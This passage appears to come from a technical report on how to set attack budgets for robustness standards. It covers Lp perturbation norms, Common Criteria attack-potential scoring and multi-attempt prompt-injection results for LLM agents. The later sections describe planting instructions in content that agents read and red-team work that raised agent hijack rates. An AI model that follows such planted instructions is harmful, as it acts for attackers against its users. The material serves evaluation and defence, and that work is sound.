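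The origin of 4/255 is harder to trace. Tramèr and Boneh used it for CIFAR-10, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) includes it in a set of test budgets, next to an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. (The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.)

The best evidence that nobody derived these budgets from real attackers is a 2018 review by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most ε in some Lp distance. They knew of no applied work under these rules that tried to secure a real system and analysed the threats to it. Goodfellow, who helped write both this review and the 2014 paper that introduced FGSM, had meant such attacks as a toy problem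 that would be easy to evaluate, and he and his colleagues hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. The review doesn't cover work after 2018, but the first two budgets were already in use by then.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, choose sizes more systematically, with a method that also works for attacks such as artificial fog, where "8 out of 255" has no meaning. They find a range of sizes for each attack. The minimum is the largest size at which an adversarially trained model, under attack, does about as well as an ordinary model does on unaltered pictures. The maximum is the size at which the trained model's accuracy falls below 25%, or at which the pictures start to confuse people. This makes sizes roughly comparable across attacks. But it ties them to what present defences can withstand, so a committee that used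 this method alone would be basing the requirement on the products it has to judge.

### Starting from the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues would begin with the system and the people who have a reason to fool it. They ask what the attacker wants, who supplies the starting input, what must remain true of that input after the change, and whether anyone is watching. They sort the answers into five sets of rules and look for a plausible example of each.

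| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that no person can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for a normal input | A disguise worn past a face recognition camera and a guard |
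| Content-constrained input | Anything that still delivers the payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

Their main finding is the empty cell in the first row. They found no product or service where the attack depended on a change that nobody notices, though an attacker may prefer one, for example because it stays in use longer before anyone blocks it. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, add a border or film a television screen, because the viewers want to see the match and will put up with these changes.

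They are just as sceptical of the examples researchers usually give. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid a speeding ticket can use fake mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs. A subtly altered plate that the software misreads is a worse choice, because anyone wrongly ticketed can challenge the photograph and bring in a human reviewer.

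Gilmer and colleagues tested how permissive rules change a result, using the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. When the attacker could freely change the background, defined as every pixel more than two steps from a bright one, accuracy fell to 0% even though the digit stayed intact. In a second attack, which needed no access to the model's parameters, they drew a single line across the image at a random angle and position. The median number of tries before the model made an error was six.

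A requirement derived in this way would look different from ε = 8/255. For the streaming filter, the requirement might be to recognise a protected broadcast after someone crops up to 20% from each edge, adds a border of any colour, or re-films the screen at an angle of up to 30 degrees. Those figures are invented, but a platform could get real ones by measuring the pirated streams it has already caught. Some of these limits are still sizes, in percentages and degrees. For spam or malware, there may be no useful size to limit, and the budget would have to be set in queries, hours or money.

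This approach also has drawbacks. The list describes attackers seen so far, and they will change their methods once the filter blocks the old ones. Testing also requires more human review. With a small L∞ budget, the tester can assume that the right answer hasn't changed and run thousands of attacks unattended, but when any content-preserving change is allowed, somebody has to check that the content was in fact preserved.

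### Small changes as a minimum

Defenders of small budgets can accept most of this and still argue that every system should pass a small-change test. If an image classifier changes its answer because each colour value moved by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the new answer is wrong, whatever real attackers prefer. An attacker who may make large changes may also make small ones, so a system that fails on the small changes also fails on the larger set.

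That logic is sound wherever the attacker can make the small changes. An attacker who uploads image files to a content filter controls every pixel, but a driver with a muddy number plate doesn't, and a malware detector's input has no pixels to change. The printed-photograph experiments of Kurakin and colleagues suggest that some small changes survive being photographed, so the test still has some value for physical systems, but it is no longer a strict minimum for them.

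Goodfellow defends part of the case for studying small changes in a dissenting passage of the review by Gilmer and colleagues. His co-authors argue that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. They criticise many defences for raising the error rate on ordinary inputs, because an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until one fails. Goodfellow replies that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Errors caused by small changes are predictable, since FGSM finds one with very high probability on most undefended models, and the same altered input often fools other models.

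He would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attacks occur. The review reproduces a comparison in which a defended model does better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs come from attackers who follow the specified L∞ rules. A social network's filter for banned images might well receive that many, but a hospital's X-ray software almost certainly wouldn't. Even so, one successful attack on the hospital's software could do so much harm that counting errors is the wrong measure.

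The word "minimum" is also misleading here, because a competent product wouldn't pass without special effort. Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 95.7% of pictures correctly, but 0% under L∞ attack at 4/255. A small-change minimum would therefore oblige most providers to use adversarial training or some other defence, and to accept its effect on accuracy elsewhere.

### How L∞ and L2 budgets overlap

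Even a small-change minimum depends on the distance. For an input with d values, the two distances always satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\;\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left half holds because the sum of squares in the L2 distance includes the square of the largest change. The right half holds because each of the d squares is at most the square of the largest change, so their sum is at most d times that square.

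With two input values, the changes allowed by an L∞ budget of ε form a square centered on the original input, with sides of length 2ε. A circle of radius ε fits exactly inside the square, and a circle of radius ε√2 passes through its corners. With d input values, the L∞ ball of size ε (the set of all changes within that budget) contains the L2 ball of radius ε and lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d.

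The corners move much further from the original as the number of input values grows. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. With ε = 8/255, the inner radius is about 0.0314 and the outer radius is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so it lands on a corner, 1.74 from the original, unless a colour value reaches its minimum or maximum first.

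An L2 budget of 0.5 on the same pictures falls between the two radii, so neither set of changes contains the other. The L2 attacker may move one colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit, while the L∞ attacker may move all 3,072 values by 8/255, which produces an L2 distance more than three times the L2 limit. A model that withstands every L∞ change of 8/255 is guaranteed to withstand L2 changes only up to 0.0314, enough to move a single colour value by eight of its 255 steps. The same two radii determine how a mathematical guarantee in one distance converts to the other.

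The gap widens with resolution. For a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, √d is about 388, so an L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 distance of up to about 6.1. A committee therefore can't apply an L2 budget from experiments on tiny pictures to X-rays.

Other families of changes hardly overlap with either ball. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is usually a large change in any Lp distance. Where a black area meets a white one, the shift changes pixel values by the full 255, about 32 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

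### From one attack family to another

Geometry shows only what a guarantee must cover, but a model trained against one family of changes might still resist others in practice. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by training separate models against single families and attacking each model with several. On MNIST the budgets were 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2, and on CIFAR-10 they were 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) in L1. The spatial attacker could rotate a picture up to 30 degrees and shift it up to 3 pixels. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 test pictures that the model still classified correctly. A dash means they gave no figure, and the values marked "about" follow from their averages.

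| Dataset and training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, against L∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | under 1 |
| MNIST, against L1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | – |
| MNIST, against L2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | – |
| MNIST, against rotation and shift | 0.0 | – | – | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, against L∞ | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | about 9 |
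| CIFAR-10, against L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, against rotation and shift | 0.0 | – | – | about 83 |

The MNIST model with 91.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks is no better against L1 attacks than a model with no defence. Some robustness carries over between L1 and L2, and on CIFAR-10 the L1 model keeps 53.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks, so the amount that carries over depends on the pair of attack types and on the dataset. Almost no robustness carries over between pixel changes and rotations in either direction.

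Testing with PGD alone would have missed part of this weakness. When Tramèr and Boneh attacked the L∞-trained MNIST model with the L2 version of PGD, the model kept 78.1% accuracy, but an attack that doesn't use gradients reduced that to 14%.

They also give a reason some families may be incompatible. In an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1, each input has one strong clue to its label and many weak ones. An L∞ attacker can nudge all the weak clues until they point the wrong way but can't reverse the strong one. An L1 attacker can use the whole budget to reverse the strong clue. An input labelled +1 after the L∞ attack then looks the same as an input labelled −1 after the L1 attack, because in both the strong clue points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. Any answer is wrong for one of them, so a classifier's accuracies against the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which is no better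 than guessing. Real pictures are less clear-cut, as the L1 model on CIFAR-10 shows.

Training against several families at once helps, but robustness to one family can conflict with robustness to another. On CIFAR-10, the best such model withstood both L∞ and L1 attacks on 61.1% of pictures, compared with the 66.2% that would have been possible without any conflict. For L∞, L1 and L2 together on MNIST, the result was 52.4%, compared with a possible 71.8%.

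Even that doesn't cover an attacker who combines different types of change. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget on a rotation and the rest on pixel changes. The CIFAR-10 model trained against both was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one for each picture, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could mix them. The corresponding MNIST model fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 changes made much less difference (61.1% to 58.0%). So a standard that lists "pixel changes" and "rotations" as separate permitted changes has to state whether the attacker may combine them, because otherwise a tester can leave out the harder attack and still comply.

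Kang and colleagues tested how models do against attacks that their developers never trained on, which is closer to what a regulator would ask. They used 100 of ImageNet's classes and six held-out attacks: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression data, and artificial fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). For each attack, the score compares a model's accuracy, summed over six attack sizes, with the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves, which counts as 100. The last column averages the scores for the six attacks.

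| L∞ training budget (out of 255) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Score against L∞ | Average score, held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against L∞ changes helps against every attack tested when the budget is at most 4/255. As the budget rises from 8/255 to 16/255, the model keeps improving against L∞ attacks but gets worse against attacks it wasn't trained on, and an L∞ test would show only the improvement. The customary 4/255 for ImageNet therefore looks fairly sensible as a training budget, though these results come from one network design on a subset of the data. A standard that raised the L∞ budget to 16/255 to be stricter could push developers towards models that are weaker against fog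 and warping.

L2 training did better, with a best average of 50.7 on the held-out attacks. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. A revised version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann et al., 2019) added eighteen new attacks outside the Lp distances to the test.

Newer work hasn't removed the problem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks and starts from a CIFAR-10 model already trained against L∞ changes. Further training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which resemble natural alterations of a picture, but training on most of the semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to Lp attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews the field and describes the gains so far as limited, whether from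 multi-attack training, new training objectives, larger models or ensembles.

A committee needs to test each family of changes an attacker could use, rather than test one convenient family and assume the system withstands the others. If the committee finds that attackers could use both printed patches and rotations, it needs a separate test and size limit for each.

### When the budget changes the right answer

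A large enough budget breaks the assumption that an attack leaves the right answer unchanged. With an L∞ budget of 1.0, an attacker could replace any MNIST digit with any other, so only a model that gave every image the same answer would count as robust.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this already happens at commonly used budgets. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they looked for the smallest change that would turn it into a different digit, by aligning it with similar-looking digits of other classes. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

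| L∞ budget | Label changed, automated (%) | Label changed, by hand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

At the customary limit of 0.3, about a fifth of the automated alterations changed a picture's correct label. An ordinary model agreed with the new human label on 33% of those pictures. The model adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on none of them, because it had learned to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

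A mathematical guarantee doesn't help here, because the proof assumes the original label is correct throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues examined a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations, it gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the proof would suggest. Its labels matched the human labels on 63% of those alterations and on only 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to include changes that altered the label people gave, so a buyer would misunderstand what was guaranteed.

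For colour photographs the limits are less certain. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and another study in which changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Limits of 8/255 and 4/255 therefore probably leave some margin.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that some attacks within the 8/255 limit change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. They trained CIFAR-10 models of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves to predict how accuracy under attack grows with computation. Their best model reached 74% under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks, about three points above the previous record. The curves level off near 90%. The researchers also showed people the attacked pictures that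 had fooled the model. People no longer recognized one attacked horse as a horse, for example. Roughly 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so the researchers estimated that human accuracy under attack is about 90% too.

Bartoldson and colleagues call their human evaluation small-scale, so the 10% is a rough figure. If that figure is about right, about 10 of the 26 percentage points the best model loses come from pictures on which it may have been right to change its answer. A pass mark above 90% at this budget would reward a model for disagreeing with people. Even 90% is far out of reach by scale alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

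A smaller budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even MNIST models trained at budgets below 0.1 missed more changes to an image's true label than an ordinary model did. The problem comes from measuring change with a simple distance. In one of their examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. They prove that constructing a distance without this flaw would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any picture by finding the nearest labelled neighbour.

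Human labelling still gives a committee a practical upper limit. It could attack a robust model at several budgets, show the results to people who haven't seen the originals, and keep the largest budget at which nearly everyone gives the original label. For X-rays, those people would have to be radiologists. The committee would need to repeat the exercise as defences improve, because a budget that preserves the label in attacks on today's models may not do so in attacks on later ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

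## Setting a budget by attacker effort

When an attack has no sensible ε, as with a spam email, a disguise or an instruction planted in a document, a committee can instead limit the time, skill, access and equipment the attacker may use. Testers of smartcards and other security products have worked this way for decades, and their method carries over fairly well to face recognition. The limits for language models need different units, mostly attempts and expert hours.

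### The attack-potential score

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The developer claims a level of resistance, and an independent laboratory tries to break the product. Under the evaluation manual (Common Criteria, 2022), the laboratory scores each attack by its *attack potential*, the effort needed to find and exploit a weakness. It rates five factors and adds up the points.

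| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
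| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

The developer shares "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps "sensitive" knowledge within particular teams, and limits "critical" knowledge to a few individuals. The window of opportunity is easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, and difficult if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the attacker can't get enough access, for example because a patrol would catch them first, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible in that setting. The evaluator gives no points for the attacker's motivation, because it is hard to turn into a probability of attack.

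Attackers can often trade one factor for another, such as expertise for time, and the evaluator uses the combination with the lowest total score. That total puts the attack in a band, which determines which level of AVA_VAN, the scheme's label for vulnerability analysis, the developer can still claim for the product.

| Points of the cheapest successful attack | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can claim |
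|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

One successful attack is enough for a product to fail. If a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 and the laboratory breaks the product with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails, although it would have passed at AVA_VAN.4.

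The manual also explains how to choose the level, which is the problem a robustness committee faces. Whoever writes the requirement lists every attack that must not succeed, scores each one, and requires resistance to at least the highest band on the list. A committee writing a standard for border gates could set the level this way without referring to pixel changes.

Evaluators must also search harder for vulnerabilities at higher levels. The search is unstructured at AVA_VAN.2, focuses on areas of concern at AVA_VAN.3, and follows a plan set in advance at AVA_VAN.4 and 5. Below AVA_VAN.3, Common Criteria doesn't require evaluators to know conference papers or university theses. This is reasonable for a firewall, but researchers publish most attacks on image classifiers in such papers and theses, so an evaluator could follow the manual at AVA_VAN.2 and never try PGD.

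ISO and IEC publish the same method under the number ISO/IEC 18045. The points above come from the 2022 text, which matches the ISO/IEC edition in technical wording, according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), was published in May with revised terms and evaluation steps. Its annex on vulnerability assessment is normative, so evaluators using the new edition need to take their point values from that annex.

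Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and notes that they may need adjusting to the technology. The smartcard industry has adjusted them, with its own point tables and higher bands, so a card needs 31 points or more to count as resistant to attackers with High potential. A score of 21 therefore means different things for a smartcard and a firewall. The smartcard method also scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, according to a presentation by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips. The EU's certification scheme uses the version in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025).

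### Scoring an attack on a face-recognition gate

Suppose an office building has a gate that compares each visitor's face with photographs of the staff. A man who doesn't work there wants to pass as a particular employee by wearing glasses with a printed pattern.

In one version, an insider at the gate's manufacturer gives him the model's parameters. He is proficient but not an expert, works out the pattern on an ordinary computer in under two weeks, and visits the gate once. In the other version, he knows only what the manufacturer has published. He has to be an expert, because he must build a substitute model and hope that a pattern designed on it also works on the real one. The work takes almost two months, including several weeks of testing glasses at the gate.

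| Factor | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks, 2 | Two months, 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient, 3 | Expert, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive, 7 | Public, 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy, 1 | Moderate, 4 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 |
| Total | 13 (Enhanced-Basic) | 17 (Moderate) |

If both attacks work, the one that requires less effort determines the rating, and the gate qualifies only for AVA_VAN.2. If the laboratory never considered a leak, the gate would receive AVA_VAN.3.

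Seven of the 13 points come from obtaining the model's parameters. If the manufacturer had built the gate on a freely downloadable model, the knowledge score would be 0, the total would be 6, and the gate would fail at every level. White-box tests in research give the attacker the parameters, whereas Common Criteria adds points for the difficulty of obtaining them, so a manufacturer gets credit for keeping them secret. That credit is fair as long as the parameters stay secret, but a single leak removes all seven points, and a leaked model is much harder to replace than a leaked key.

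The score also depends on the evaluator's judgement. If an evaluator rated the man with the leaked parameters as an expert, the same gate would score 16 points and receive a higher level. Common Criteria allows intermediate values near a boundary, which makes the jumps smaller but gives the evaluator even more discretion.

### Attack levels in biometric testing

Biometric testers use a simpler system for the same purpose. They call showing a fake to the sensor a presentation attack. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against such attacks, a laboratory groups the fakes into "species", such as printed photographs or silicone masks, and reports the error rate for each species separately, so a good result against photographs can't offset a bad one against masks. The standard adopts the concept of attack potential but sets no pass mark.

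The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, reduces the scoring to three levels. Roughly, a layman can make a Level A fake in a day with ordinary equipment, a proficient person needs up to a week for Level B, and an expert needs more than a week for Level C. FIDO's certification covers Levels A and B and limits how often each species of fake may succeed. Both versions of the glasses attack take more than a week, so they would fall outside the test.

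Common Criteria evaluations classify an attack as successful or not, then rate the effort it took. FIDO sets the effort in advance and measures how often the fakes get through. FIDO's method is closer to what a robustness standard needs, because machine-learning systems usually fail only some of the time under a given attack. It also costs less to repeat, since a laboratory can make the same fakes for every product. Its weakness is that testers don't look for low-effort attacks that aren't on the list.

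### Adapting the table to machine learning

An ISO/IEC project is adapting the Common Criteria table to machine learning. The proposal, published by the British Standards Institution as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, describes an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, mainly for face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. The project began on 18 September 2025 (DIN, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*) and had reached the end of a comment round on a working draft by June 2026, according to ISO. A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, would extend the wider Common Criteria standards to AI functions (Common Criteria users' forum, CCUF, 2026).

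The proposal addresses a practical problem. A laboratory has to search public sources for possible attacks, but it cannot read every relevant paper in an evaluation that should take a few months. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in their titles, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. The laboratory could discard papers whose attacks need more effort than the target level covers, but the general table does not help it score the attacks.

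The proposed remedy restates the five factors in terms the papers already report: black-box or white-box access, GPU time (hours on the processors that run neural networks), the smallest number of queries needed, and how noticeable the change is. It also matches the results to the three assurance levels of the EU's Cybersecurity Act.

- For low-risk personal uses, the laboratory would concentrate on black-box attacks by people who know little about deep learning.
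- For something like an automatic supermarket checkout, it would test physical attacks that have worked in the real world, such as a patch stuck on a bottle, and spend little time on changes to digital images.
- For autonomous driving, it would assume an attacker with full knowledge, including the training data and the details of any defence, and would make promising digital attacks work under real camera angles and lighting.

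This is a sensible way to ration a laboratory's time, and it would give researchers a reason to report how much effort their attacks take. Including noticeability also makes the size of the change count again, as one of several factors in effort, because an inconspicuous patch takes more work than a garish one.

The lowest level looks too lenient, though. At that level the laboratory would ignore attacks that require training a model to produce the adversarial pattern, because an attacker who knows little about deep learning couldn't train one. But such an attacker could use a pattern that somebody else has already posted online.

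A single total may also be unable to represent the effort at all. *RMF* (2024) presents a framework for measuring the risks of machine-learning components and tests it in a case study on autonomous vehicles. It reports that no single value could represent the attacker's effort, so the user has to read four values separately. Adding points assumes a fixed exchange rate between two weeks of work and a borrowed secret. Smartcard evaluators can base that rate on long experience, but nobody has comparable experience with attacks on neural networks. For now, a standard would therefore do better to publish the individual factors along with the sum.

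### When someone publishes the attack

Common Criteria notes that a lack of expertise stops limiting attackers once other people freely distribute tools that need little skill. In the table, a downloaded script counts as standard equipment, worth no points.

Suppose a researcher releases a program that designs the printed glasses from one photograph of the victim, without needing the gate's parameters. A layman can download it, print the glasses within a week and walk up to the gate. The attack without the model now scores 2 points, 1 for time and 1 for access, down from 17. The gate therefore fails at every level, although the gate itself has not changed.

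Publishing an attack makes it easier to repeat against any software, but the problem is especially serious for machine learning. A published smartcard attack may still leave each new attacker with delicate work on a physical card, which is one reason for scoring identification and exploitation separately. With a published adversarial pattern or prompt, almost all the effort lies in identification, so the next attacker has little left to do. A certificate issued on the basis of a 17-point attack therefore reflects the effort its inventor needed, which is much more than later attackers need.

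Scoring every attack as if it were already public would avoid the problem, but nearly every system would fail, and there would be no way to reward one that is hard to break for the first time. It seems better to report both the effort of finding the attack and the effort of repeating it with the finder's notes. The manual already assumes that the evaluator produces a step-by-step script for using the attack on another copy of the product, so the laboratory could use that script to estimate the effort of repeating it.

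### Counting attempts

For language models, the most common budget is the number of attempts an attacker gets. Much of the evidence concerns agents, models that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser. An attacker may get an agent to act for them by planting instructions in something it reads, and can usually try again after a failure.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

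$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A single-attempt result is therefore a poor measure of safety if the attacker can make 100 attempts. To keep the attacker's overall chance of success below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the single-attempt rate to about 0.05%.

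Attempts also convert into time. Common Criteria works through a terminal protected by a number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no simple sequences. In the worst case, users choose four digits, which leaves 5,026 possibilities, and the attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures but resets its count after five minutes, so a patient attacker can make 60 guesses an hour and gets in after about 42 hours. A layman can do this, and the manual gives the attack a single point. (It calls the result too low to rate, while its own table puts everything from 0 to 9 in the Basic band. The terminal fails either way.)

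If each attempt to attack an agent has an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker needs 500 attempts on average, which takes a little over eight hours at one a minute. If the provider blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, those 500 attempts require 50 accounts. Rate limits and account checks can therefore add to the attacker's effort without making the model more robust, and a standard has to specify whether they count.

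They help much less when the attacker doesn't need an account. If someone plants an instruction on a popular web page and 10,000 agents read it, an attack with a 0.2% success rate hijacks about 20 of them for the effort of writing one page.

### What the measured curves look like

Developers and testers have published several results for more than one attempt. The last column in this table shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

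| Model and test | One attempt (%) | Several attempts (%) | Formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks | 57 | 80 after 25 | nearly 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 33.6 after 10 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7 | 63.0 after 100 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 | 78.6 after 200 | nearly 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5 | 5.5 after 15 | 7.2 |
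| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2 | 2.0 after 15 | 3.0 |

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures come from US government tests described below. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The news site VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The figures in the last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

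Every measured figure is below the prediction, some by a wide margin. For Opus 4.6, the formula predicts a rate above 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but attackers needed 200 attempts to reach that rate. The gap for Opus 5 could be very small, because its single-attempt rate of 0.2% is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%.

The most likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are immune to an attack, and each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of all tasks. By then most of the vulnerable tasks have already been compromised, so further attempts add little. The shortfall is reassuring about the hard tasks, but it also means that the easy ones are much more vulnerable than the average suggests.

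So nobody can calculate the result for 100 attempts from the result for one, or vice versa. Opus 4.5's 63% after 100 attempts matches the formula's result for a single-attempt rate of 1%, but its actual single-attempt rate was 4.7%. A standard meant to cover attackers who make 100 attempts has to require a test with 100 attempts.

Real attackers can also do better than a fixed list of prompts, because they learn from each failure. The formula leaves this out too, and this omission makes it underestimate their success rather than overestimate it.

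### Comparing system cards

According to Schneier on Security, the Opus 5 card shows that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best rival model, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is about as fair as published figures get, because the models were tested on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts, but the company whose model came first also published the table.

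Results from different tests are hardly comparable. VentureBeat reports that, before safeguards, an attacker that adapted to Opus 4.8's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments. This is about sixty times the 0.5% rate for the same model on the Gray Swan benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one kind of interface, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If that score is one minus the failure rate, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI did not publish figures by number of attempts alongside the score.

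The interface can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers using a graphical interface succeeded most of the time. External safeguards, such as filters that look for planted instructions, lowered the attackers' success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension with Opus 4.5, an earlier set of safeguards lowered the success rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

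A success rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks worked in 2.3% of scenarios, a sample of 129 would still show no successes about one time in twenty. The result therefore rules out rates much above 2%, but only if the scenarios resemble those agents meet in use. The test could miss a rate of 1%, which would be a serious problem with thousands of agents at work.

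A budget of "100 attempts" is incomplete. The requirement should also define an attempt, specify the interface and safeguards, and state whether the attacker may revise the attack after seeing the result. It should count successes per scenario as well as overall, because an overall average can obscure a few very weak tasks.

### The CAISI hijacking tests

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, demonstrated these points in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The paper describes tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the Slack messaging service and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task and came across data containing hostile instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent carried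 them out.

The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded against the model 11% of the time. Red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the red-teamers had not designed them for those settings.

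The two tests used much the same model, tasks and access, and the added effort accounted for the higher hijack rate. If a standard had required resistance to AgentDojo's own attacks, the system's recorded failure rate would have been 11%, even though a skilled team could hijack it four times out of five.

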